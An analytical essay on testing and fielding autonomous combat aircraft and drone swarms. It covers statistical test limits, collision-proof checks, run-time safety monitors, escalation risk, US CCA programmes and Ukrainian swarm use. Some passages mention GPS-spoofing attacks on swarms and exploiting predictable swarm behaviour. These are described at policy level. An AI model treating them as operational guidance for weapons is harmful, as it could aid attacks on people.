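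Engineers can also search for failures deliberately. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a way to find false position signals that make simulated drones collide. The searches covered swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones with position errors of 5 or 10 metres. They succeeded in 28 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the swarm and its control algorithm, and took longer for larger swarms. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a swarm has no weakness.

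All these results depend on the simulator. In the 34-drone simulator, every drone exchanges messages, decides and moves in the same step, but real radios do not synchronize drones this way. Verdoucq and colleagues calibrated their simulator with data from real flights, yet their ten quadcopters needed different alignment settings outdoors.

Enemy weapons are harder to model because testers cannot calibrate the models on a test range. According to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce accurate, validated models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two validated threat models available for operational tests. A swarm could therefore pass 30,000 simulated battles that no longer reflect how the enemy fights.

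### Real aircraft and virtual enemies

Mixed live and virtual flights, such as those in DARPA's CODE programme, test real engines, radios and flight controls without the danger of putting many jets in the air at once. In a US Navy flight in December 2025, a virtual F/A-18 sent two BQM-177A jets orders to defend assigned patrol locations. When simulated enemy aircraft moved in, the jets responded as ordered, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026).

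The test included only one pair of real aircraft. Adding virtual aircraft would not show how a larger group interacts physically, because only real jets can jam each other's radios, fly through each other's wake or collide.

Full simulation can cover cases where range safety, secrecy or cost rules out a live test. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator, made adequate F-35 testing possible because it could present denser threats than an open-air range. DOT&E now wants similar facilities for autonomous systems, as well as ranges that can handle several uncrewed systems at once.

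### Proving that two drones will not collide

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system obeys a rule in every case a model covers. It works much better for simple rules, such as "no two drones may occupy the same space", than for a complete air battle.

Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, ran a collision check on eight outdoor quadcopters. Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, then broadcasts it. If two boxes do not overlap, the drones cannot collide in that time, provided the model used to calculate the boxes is right. When a drone detects an overlap, it brakes and hovers.

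The box allows for errors of 1.5 metres in position and 1.5 metres a second in speed. For a drone flying at 10 metres a second, the box extends from 1.5 metres behind the drone's measured position to 47.5 metres ahead of it (1.5 + 11.5 × 4).

The researchers tested the check by ordering the drones to the same point. The software detected all 140 impending collisions an average of 3.2 seconds ahead, and the drones avoided them. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on swarms and multi-robot systems and found that only 8 per cent included outdoor experiments and only 1 per cent flew more than three drones.

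By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent after 140 successes. The programme included only six flights with all eight drones. Even if all six succeeded, those flights alone could not rule out a failure rate of 39 per cent.

Phillips and colleagues first tested the software in a simulator with a perfect radio network. Outdoors, about 40 per cent of the messages were lost. They calculated that at least one of five consecutive messages would arrive 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), but this assumes that losses are independent, and a hill or a jammer can block all five. Mathematics can be used to prove that two boxes do not overlap, but a drone may not receive the other box in time.

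The method would also need major changes for jets. A jet cannot brake and hover. Each box also covers the whole four seconds, so two jets flying one behind the other, 500 metres apart at 200 metres a second, would have overlapping boxes even if the gap never changed. Using a separate box for each moment would reduce these false alarms but would require more computing and longer messages.

The drones' computers had the capacity to check nearly 4,000 neighbours, but Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to fail well before a swarm reaches that size.

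### Monitors that can take the controls

A learned policy is too complicated for this kind of proof. Engineers can instead pair it with a run-time monitor, which watches the aircraft in flight and overrides the policy before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. In the Simplex design, a small, verified controller then takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do everything the learned policy does.

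Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version that they flew on the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16. Their monitor, Guardrails, constantly predicts what would happen if the jet began a backup manoeuvre, such as a turn away from a boundary. As the predicted safety margin shrinks, the monitor shifts control from the pilot to the backup. In simplified form,

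command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command,

where *λ* rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the pilot asks to roll towards the boundary at 20 degrees a second and the backup asks to roll away at 10. With *λ* at 0.8, the jet rolls away at 4 degrees a second.

In September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to fly a jet past the limits that Guardrails enforces. Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights. It kept the jet within its altitude limits and out of restricted airspace, but the load on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the controls behaved in more complex ways than the model represented. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bounced gently up and down.

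The VISTA can fly under AI control, but these flights did not test the monitor with a learned policy. A policy might push against a limit for much longer than a pilot would, or switch rapidly between commands. The flights also used only fixed boundaries. In a swarm, a hundred monitors might start escape manoeuvres together, and a turn that would be safe for an aircraft flying alone could take it into its neighbour. The monitors would have to share their intended escapes, so lost messages would again be a problem.

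Carrying out a mission correctly takes more than preventing crashes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that vehicle-level safety checks were not enough when simulated cars received faulty high-level commands, including when a learned driving policy supplied them. Similarly, a hundred drones could avoid every collision while searching the wrong valley, so a swarm needs a second monitor that compares its actions with the commander's order.

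### Updated software and adaptive enemies

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the system under test does not change. Phillips and colleagues changed their software between two test phases, after some calculations took about 15 milliseconds instead of the permitted 5. The change fixed that problem, but the longest message delay rose from under one second in the first phase to almost 2.8 seconds in the second. A delay that long would use up most of a four-second warning. They do not attribute the delay to the update, and the network may have caused it, but the two phases did not test the same system under the same conditions.

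Suppose a firm updates its mission autonomy every week and flies ten group tests a day. Each version gets 70 flights. Even if all of them succeed, they show only that the failure rate is probably below about 4 per cent. Engineers can rerun old simulations overnight and argue that earlier evidence still applies to the unchanged parts of the software. That argument is reasonable for an independent engine controller, but weak when an update changes how aircraft share tasks, because such a change can alter the behaviour of the whole group. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review after substantial changes, but someone must still decide which changes are substantial.

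Mixed formations add more cases to test. The Air Force has two types of CCA and is funding three firms' mission software for them. If each firm's software can fly either aircraft, there are six kinds of wingman and 21 possible pairings, including pairs of the same kind.

A fault that appears once in 10,000 random flights will appear much more often if an enemy learns how to trigger it. Even a reliable response can become a weakness if the enemy can predict it, for instance if a swarm always sends its nearest six drones to investigate a decoy. Scharre calls exploiting predictable behaviour in this way "behavioral hacking".

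Tests rarely include an opponent that looks for the swarm's weaknesses. In the outdoor flights by Verdoucq and colleagues, the intruder drone flew automatically towards the centre of the flock, then waited outside the test area for the flock to settle before approaching again. The pause made the flock's response easier to measure, but a real attacker would probably attack again while the flock was still disordered. A better test would give a separate team time to study the swarm and reward the team for finding failures.

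### Fights that start faster than people can react

Testing is hardest when the opponent is another autonomous formation, because neither side will give the other its software. Scharre compares this with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Investigators and researchers dispute the causes, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices drop too fast, but Scharre notes that nobody can call "time out" in a war.

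Suppose Blue's software sends an average of 1.25 aircraft to meet each approaching Red aircraft, and Blue expects Red to send 0.7 in response to each of those. Each exchange then multiplies the number of Red aircraft by 1.25 × 0.7 = 0.875, so the confrontation dies down. But if Red's software sends one aircraft for each Blue aircraft, each exchange multiplies the number by 1.25. Four Red aircraft become about 24 after eight exchanges, which takes two minutes if each exchange lasts 15 seconds. This could happen even if both sides had tested their rules carefully, because the tests could have relied on a wrong guess about how the other side would respond.

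Scharre argues that people can limit the damage from mistakes they fail to prevent. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. An operator had approved the first shot after the system mistook the Tornado for a missile. According to CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the think tank edition of his study, people kept the errors from becoming mass fratricide. A fully autonomous system could have repeated its mistake until it ran out of missiles, and identical systems could have done the same elsewhere.

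Critics can reply that aircraft are slower than share trades because they have to fly to the fight, and that they run out of fuel and missiles. The flash crash also happened in a market whose members had chosen to let software trade at high speed. Commanders have good reasons to be more careful. Even the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, which favours a ban, says that the danger of rapid fratricide encourages armed forces to keep people as a fail-safe.

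*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that fears of a sudden machine-speed war may misjudge how armed forces use computers, because decades of military automation have brought more complicated organisations, coordination problems and long, frustrating conflicts. An article from NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher, notes that American weapons must already pass safety reviews, whether autonomous or not.

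These objections are stronger against an automatic war than against an automatic skirmish. Reviewers can test how Blue's aircraft respond, but not how Red's will. Two patrols would run out of fuel or missiles, but only after their fight had destroyed dozens of aircraft and perhaps killed people. Humans would probably still decide whether to send more forces, unless both sides had automated that too, but only after the first losses. Scharre later asks, in a passage Luisa Rodriguez quotes, how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed.

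Limiting the number of attacks allowed under an area approval would also restrict the damage if the software misjudged the opponent. However, an enemy could use decoys to exhaust the limit just before a real attack, so commanders would have to set a separate limit for defence against incoming missiles.

### Whether cheap aircraft need less testing

For a loyal wingman, testers can list the main situations: a lost link, a wrong order, a failed sensor, or another aircraft too close. For a flock, they must also test how the aircraft share tasks and how the group responds when it loses members. A flock of 24 aircraft can lose three in 2,024 different combinations. A swarm of 100 can lose ten in about 17 trillion, so testers can only sample the possibilities and look for limits that hold in all of them.

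Cheap aircraft seem to need less testing, because not every drone in a swarm has to return. If a $2,000 drone crashes once in a hundred flights, the average loss is $20 a flight. Spending years to reduce that rate to one in 10,000 would make little sense for flights over an empty range.

This argument covers the loss of the drone but not the harm it can do. A cheap drone with a warhead can kill the same friendly soldiers as an expensive one. It also matters whether the drones fail separately or together. If each drone has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on each flight, a swarm of a hundred loses about one per flight, but if the failures come from a shared software fault, the whole swarm may fail once in a hundred flights.

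A sensible standard would therefore allow frequent losses of single drones but require much stronger evidence that the swarm stays inside its boundary, stops when ordered and does not attack the wrong targets. The strictest requirements should apply to small, separate pieces of software, because proofs and monitors work best on them.

The Air Force has kept doing basic safety work on CCAs despite their lower price. It carried inert weapons on the YFQ-44A before firing a live one, and the YFQ-42A crash led to a pause in flights even though nobody was hurt. But it has brought operators into testing earlier. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes operator-driven experiments meant to speed up delivery. These can expose problems that engineers would miss, but flights intended mainly to try new tactics provide few repeated trials of any one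 behaviour.

Low drone prices are a good reason to test more. A programme that can afford to lose drones can fly a hundred of them close together, let some fail and have a test team play the enemy, while a programme with a few jets has to simulate much of this. Flying a real swarm 300 times without a group failure would still support only an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the group failure rate, but it would reveal problems with radios, wind and crowded airspace that 30,000 simulated flights could miss.

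## Whether the stages are arriving in order

Wassmuth and Blair's 2018 scheme put loyal wingmen first, but by early December 2026 the US Air Force was still testing them, while Ukrainian units had been attacking trenches with small groups of coordinated drones for more than a year. Whether the stages are arriving in order depends on whether a stage counts as having arrived when somebody first demonstrates it or when ordinary units start to use it.

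| Stage | Most advanced tests | Use in war or by ordinary units |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal wingman | Missile launches by both CCA prototypes; a target drone shot down by an MQ-28 | No US squadron yet; Russia flew an S-70 over Ukraine in 2024 |
| Flock | Six real aircraft in DARPA's CODE in 2019; several CCAs in formation in October 2026 | Groups of three to eight small drones in Ukraine |
| Swarm | One commander supervising about a hundred vehicles in DARPA's OFFSET in 2021 | No confirmed case above a hundred |

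The demonstrations came in roughly the predicted order, since industry had already shown loyal wingmen by 2018, although the Perdix test of 2016 is an exception. Use in war did not follow that order.

### From 150 wingmen to 500

In September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a goal of at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032. The Air Force ultimately plans to buy about 1,000, according to AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*. The target has changed several times. Báo Mới's *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV* reports that the Air Force first wanted at least 1,000 over the whole programme, then spoke of 100 to 150 in the first phase, and in June 2026 aimed for more than 150 by the end of the decade.

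The total in MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* is easy to confuse with the earlier figure of 1,000, but it combines the 500 CCAs with 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, a cheaper type meant to succeed the Reaper in surveillance, strike, jamming and radio relay. The Massed Modular Aircraft are not wingmen in the sense of the 2018 scheme, because their main missions don't tie them to a crewed fighter.

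The earlier goal of 150 CCAs deserves more confidence than the new goal of 500, because the money for 500 is not yet in place. The Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal year 2027. That would pay for about 50 at the $20 million each it once aimed for, even if all of it went on aircraft. If the Air Force has 150 by the end of 2029, it will then need about 117 a year to reach 500 by the end of 2032. Congress had not approved the request by the autumn and was funding the government largely at the previous year's level until 11 December. General Atomics says that it is building the FQ-42 with its own money while the government's funding plans mature (*GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026)).

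The next batch of CCAs is even less settled. Up to six designs could move ahead, and the Air Force may finish refining the concepts by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

### Two missile shots and a flight to Florida

Both CCA prototypes have now launched missiles. The YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 at a simulated target in July 2026, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). The YFQ-42A followed in November, in a test announced on the 30th. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) notes that the YFQ-44A carries its missiles externally, which adds drag and makes the aircraft easier to detect by radar, while the YFQ-42A has an internal bay. Neither CCA test destroyed anything, whereas the Australian MQ-28 had shot down a real target drone in December 2025. The largest wingman programme is therefore behind a smaller one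 in shooting down targets.

A less spectacular exercise in July gives better evidence of when squadrons could use the aircraft. Over several days at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, airmen serviced and refuelled YFQ-44As, loaded them with inert missiles and launched them again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). They also measured how much equipment and how many people the aircraft would need at a remote base. A wingman that needs a large ground crew would lose much of the advantage of having no pilot.

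Exercise Emerald Flag, in Florida, was to be the first large exercise for the CCAs. On 3 December the Air Force confirmed that they had left Creech, and flight trackers showed two of each type landing at Tyndall Air Force Base. No results were available at that point. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit, who said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive mission against enemy air power. He expected the mission to be small. The MQ-28 was again first, having taken part in Valiant Shield, another large exercise, earlier in 2026.

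Neither type can currently refuel in the air, so if they made the flight of about 1,785 miles (2,870 kilometres) without stopping, both have at least that range. Even a successful exercise with four aircraft would leave the Air Force with an experimental unit and a few prototypes. It expects the first operational CCAs towards the end of the decade.

### Turkey, China and Europe

Turkey has gone further than the United States in one respect. In late November 2025 its Kızılelma, a jet-powered uncrewed fighter made by Baykar, shot down a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile, shortly before the MQ-28 did the same. Baykar presents the Kızılelma as a fighter in its own right as well as a partner for crewed aircraft. But one planned interception does not show that Turkey can keep a squadron flying every day.

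China's progress is harder to judge because most of the public evidence comes from staged displays. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, trucks carried several uncrewed jets about the size of a wingman, which proves that the designs exist but not that they fly. A Chinese air force video released that November is better evidence because it shows a GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing, in the air with a J-20 fighter. The video doesn't show that anyone in the J-20 was commanding the GJ-11, and the two-seat J-20's role as a controller remains an inference.

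European designs are mostly at an earlier stage. The German firm Helsing showed a full-size model of its CA-1 Europa in September 2025 and plans a first flight in 2027. European air forces may get wingmen sooner by adapting American aircraft. General Atomics plans to build variants of the YFQ-42A in Germany, and Dutch air force personnel attended the Creech exercise as part of joint work on common software.

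### Three drones over a trench

The best documented combat use of coordinated drones comes from Ukraine, and most of it involves Swarmer, a Ukrainian-US firm whose software divides a task among several drones. Its US chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that the company had been deploying early swarm technology in combat since April 2024 (The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*).

Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes at length a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that describes how the software works. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. An officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times. He typically flies three drones, a scout and two bombers, against a Russian trench. An operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage. The scout maps a route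 for the bombers, and the drones decide among themselves which one drops its bombs and when. If one runs low on battery, the others adapt. Other units have used up to eight drones together, and the company has tested 25.

It is less clear who chose the targets. The officer said that the operator gives the command to engage when the drones spot an enemy position. This is area approval if the command comes before the search and the software picks the trench, but target approval if it comes after the operator has seen the trench in the scout's video. Fink's account supports the second reading. He described two ways of working. In one, the drones fly to an area by themselves and human pilots take over for the attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. He also said the technology can't yet be trusted to decide what counts as a valid target. So the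 software handled navigation, the division of work and the timing, and a person probably approved each target.

Under the 2018 scheme, this is an order for a flock, because it states an aim and leaves the drones to divide the work. But three drones are few enough for a loyal wingman formation, and the operator is on the ground. Wassmuth and Blair expected the number of drones and the kind of order to change together, which did not happen in the first well documented case.

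The saving in people is also modest so far. A typical crew has included an operator, a planner and a navigator, or one person per drone. That is still fewer people than usual, because even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

Larger claims about Swarmer need care. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* credits Swarmer's systems with more than 10,000 missions but doesn't separate coordinated attacks from other flights. Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration filing summary*, an automated digest of company documents and so a weak source, lists a presentation that describes one operator controlling hundreds of drones as proven in combat, but the officer's account mentions no more than eight. The same digest says that one customer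 provided nearly all of Swarmer's revenue in 2024 and 2025 and that the company expects no new orders from it. That would be surprising if the software had already spread widely through a large army, though it doesn't show that the software works badly.

Other Ukrainian systems divide the work differently. Sine Engineering's Pasika lets drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator assigns them targets. A National Guard operator told the newspaper that the system was very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. Its advantage over individual drones presumably comes mostly from having the drones already in place.

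Ukrainian officials were more cautious than the companies in May 2026. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, said drone swarms were in the testing phase. Lieutenant General Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said projects existed but were not large-scale. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose firm The Fourth Law sells other kinds of drone autonomy, called swarms "totally overhyped". He has a commercial reason to say so, as Fink does to say the opposite. The officials' statements are compatible with Swarmer's if the officials use "swarm" to mean dozens of drones and Swarmer uses it to mean three.

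### Twenty, two hundred and thousands

Israel's forces used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 to find groups firing rockets. The Straits Times calls it the first drone swarm used in combat, although it is unclear how the drones communicated. Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate at least partly without radio. Each drone has wings of a different colour, which mark its place in a queue. If a red drone has the most important target and an orange one sees it miss, the orange drone takes over that target. Jamming can't hide the colours, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up too early, and those behind it would then move up too.

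Russia also claims to have used larger coordinated groups. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* cites an article in the Russian defence ministry's magazine, which says that groups of 20 to 30 Gerans, long-range attack drones, divided the roles of scout, decoy and striker among themselves. The article says one such group overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400 per cent in February 2026. That figure is little evidence of coordination. If a battery can engage five drones at once, any 25 that arrive together exceed its capacity by 400 per cent, even if they don't communicate. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticises the routine description of large Geran and Shahed attacks as swarms. No independent source has confirmed that the groups in the magazine article divided their roles in flight.

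In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one soldier could direct more than 200 drones. If true, that is twice the number in OFFSET. But "direct" could mean only pressing a button to start 200 prepared routes, as the operator of a drone light show does. Looking at each drone for three seconds would take a soldier ten minutes, so the software must have done nearly everything between orders. To assess the claim, an outsider would need to know how many people prepared and launched the drones, what the swarm did when it lost members or radio contact, and who approved attacks. A demonstration on China's own range can't show whether the coordination would work against an enemy, which Ukrainian units have begun to find out with three drones.

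In the United States, the swarm efforts of 2026 were small or unfinished. The first Swarm Forge experiment used four drones, and the contest for software that turns speech into swarm orders was still open in November. Meink expects American special operators to have thousands of autonomous one-way attack systems by 2032. Military Times also quotes him as expecting "tens of thousands in the inventory by 2030" in a passage about Massed Modular Aircraft, but the goal for those aircraft is 500 by 2032. Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* applies the tens of thousands to low-cost, long-range munitions, which is much more plausible. Either way, these are goals for the size of the inventory, not for how many weapons one person will command or whether the weapons will coordinate.

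### Why a small drone can't keep up with a jet

If small drones could simply grow faster, the stages might merge into one family of aircraft. Physics makes that unlikely. For an aircraft that burns fuel, the range in still air is roughly

*R* = (*ηh* / *g*) × (*L*/*D*) × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *h* is the energy in a kilogram of fuel, *η* is the share of it that the engine turns into useful work, *L*/*D* is the ratio of lift to drag, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the aircraft's masses with full and empty tanks. Jet fuel holds about 43 million joules per kilogram. With an efficiency of 20 per cent, a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 and fuel making up 30 per cent of the mass, the range is about 3,100 kilometres, close to the distance the CCAs flew to Florida.

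A battery holds about 0.9 million joules per kilogram and gets no lighter as it discharges. If it also makes up 30 per cent of the aircraft's mass, the efficiency is 60 per cent and the lift-to-drag ratio is the same, the range is about 165 kilometres. A quadcopter has no wing, and its equivalent ratio might be 2, which cuts the range to about 33 kilometres. Wind, payload and a return flight reduce it further.

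A small drone could burn jet fuel too, but its size would limit its range. If a 3,000-kilogram jet were shrunk to a tenth of its length, it would have a hundredth of the surface area and a thousandth of the mass, and so ten times as much surface per kilogram exposed to air friction. At the original speed, it would have five to ten times as much drag for its weight, depending on how much of the large jet's drag came from producing lift. With the same share of its weight as fuel and an equally efficient engine, its range would fall from 3,100 kilometres to between about 300 and 600. Real small jet engines are less efficient, so its range would be even shorter.

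The table gives rough, typical figures. The small drone's price is the one used earlier for testing, the Geran's is an outside estimate, and the CCA's is the Air Force's earlier goal.

| Aircraft | Speed | One-way range | Weapon load | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack quadcopter | 20 m/s | 10–20 km | 1–3 kg | $2,000 |
| Geran-2 | 50 m/s | Over 1,000 km | 50 kg | $50,000 |
| CCA | 250 m/s | About 2,900 km | Two AIM-120s, about 320 kg | $20 million |

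For the price of one CCA, an air force could buy 10,000 of the quadcopters or 400 Gerans. Either fleet could deliver about 20 tonnes of explosive, some sixty times the CCA's load. The quadcopters could do so only within sight of the front line, and neither type is reusable.

The Geran shows that a cheap aircraft can have long range if it gives up speed. To reach a target 1,000 kilometres away at the same time as a jet, it has to leave about four and a half hours earlier. It also spends longer under fire. A gun that covers 20 kilometres of the route and fires every ten seconds can fire 40 shots at a Geran and 8 at a CCA. Sending many Gerans is one way to compensate for their slowness.

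At the target price, a hundred CCAs would cost $2 billion, about as much as 20 fifth-generation fighters such as the F-35. This comparison is based on Meink's figures, which put the Massed Modular Aircraft at half the price of a CCA and a tenth of the price of such a fighter. Few commanders would treat a hundred aircraft at that price as interchangeable and expendable. Cost therefore favours flying jets in small formations, where somebody tracks each aircraft, and small drones in large formations without individual tracking.

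### Small drones have a head start

These differences support the first challenge to the 2018 sequence, that small, cheap swarms may mature before flocks of jets. Losing a quadcopter costs a few thousand dollars, and Ukrainian crews can try new software against a real enemy within days. One officer's unit has used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times, while the makers of the two CCA types have each announced one missile firing. Small drones can also stop or turn away when their coordination fails, so early mistakes are less dangerous to the rest of the group.

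The small flock, however, has matured in Ukraine. As a group grows from 3 drones to 100, the radio channel fills up, the number of pairs of drones multiplies, and the operator can no longer check each target. Swarmer has designed its software for up to 690 drones and was preparing a test of 100, but the design limit is unproven until somebody flies that many. Groups of five to twenty small drones could well become common in the next few years while larger ones stay rare, because a trench doesn't require a hundred drones.

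### Wingmen without a leader in the air

The second challenge is that an uncrewed fighter may not need a crewed leader. Ukraine's drone groups have none. At Woomera, the authority to fire was in a radar aircraft rather than in the fighter beside the MQ-28. Meink says that CCAs will perform many of the missions that crewed fighters fly now, which goes beyond supporting them. Putting the commander in a fighter is also expensive, because the fighter costs as much as ten Massed Modular Aircraft.

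Even without a crewed leader in the formation, someone on the ground or in an aircraft far behind still has to approve targets. The longer communications link matters little for a patrol over friendly sea, or a strike on a bridge that a planner chose the day before, but it matters a great deal in a fight against crewed aircraft under heavy jamming. Crewed leaders will probably keep that mission longest. The wingman stage would then be one of several uses of uncrewed fighters, and wouldn't have to come before the others.

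The tests so far don't settle whether the stages are arriving in order. The Air Force has directed CCAs from the ground and from an F-22, but has not released a comparison of how well the same mission goes each way. Emerald Flag could provide part of that comparison if the Air Force publishes results as well as photographs.

### All the stages in one formation

One formation may also contain every stage at once. Suppose two F-35s lead six CCAs, and one of the CCAs carries a hundred 3-kilogram drones in place of its two missiles. The drones would weigh about as much as the missiles but take up far more room. The flight leader tells that CCA exactly where to release the drones, as a pilot would order a wingman. The other five CCAs are given the aim of keeping enemy fighters away, and they divide the work among themselves as a flock. The drones operate as a swarm, with an area to search and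 a density to maintain.

The formation wouldn't stay together for long. At 250 metres a second, the jets would be 30 kilometres from the drones after two minutes, probably beyond the reach of a small drone's radio. Either somebody else would have to take over the swarm, or the pilot would have to give it every instruction before release, including when to stop. A mixed formation is therefore harder to command than a formation at any single stage, because one person has to switch between three kinds of order while the links to each group fail at different times.

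Some mixing of the stages has already happened on a smaller scale. An F-22 pilot gave an MQ-20 both waypoints and more general tasks in one flight, and OFFSET's commander could direct a whole group or a single vehicle. The three stages often describe what a commander is asking for at a given moment rather than the type of formation.

### The case for a fixed order

Wassmuth and Blair can accept most of this, since they expected the stages to coexist. The size and cost figures support that claim better than the naval history they relied on, because a quadcopter can't be improved into a CCA and a CCA can't be made cheap enough to throw away by the hundred. But coexistence fits almost any order of arrival, so it doesn't support the separate claim that flocks are a bridge between wingmen and swarms.

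There is a good argument that each stage leads to the next, because each uses parts that the previous one also needs. An aircraft that can't fly itself can't share tasks, and a group that can't divide a search among six members is unlikely to manage it with a hundred. Small drones used in war have followed this path, from one operator per drone to groups of three and then eight, with groups of 25 in tests. Jets seem to be starting on the same path, with one CCA controlled from an F-22 in October 2026, several flying in formation later that month and four sent to a large exercise in December.

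The stages arrive in order to some extent within one class of aircraft, but very little across classes. Small drones are ahead of jets because they are cheap, their users are at war, and their progress doesn't depend on fighter pilots first learning to command a wingman. Even within a class, research can get ahead of practice. OFFSET put about a hundred vehicles under one commander in 2021, three years before Swarmer's software was used in war.

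Wassmuth and Blair also meant the flock to train aviators, but Ukraine's operators moved to coordinated groups from flying single drones, and most have never led a formation from a cockpit. An air force that wants its fighter pilots to command swarms may still need the flock as a training step, but it would first have to explain why fighter pilots should have the job.
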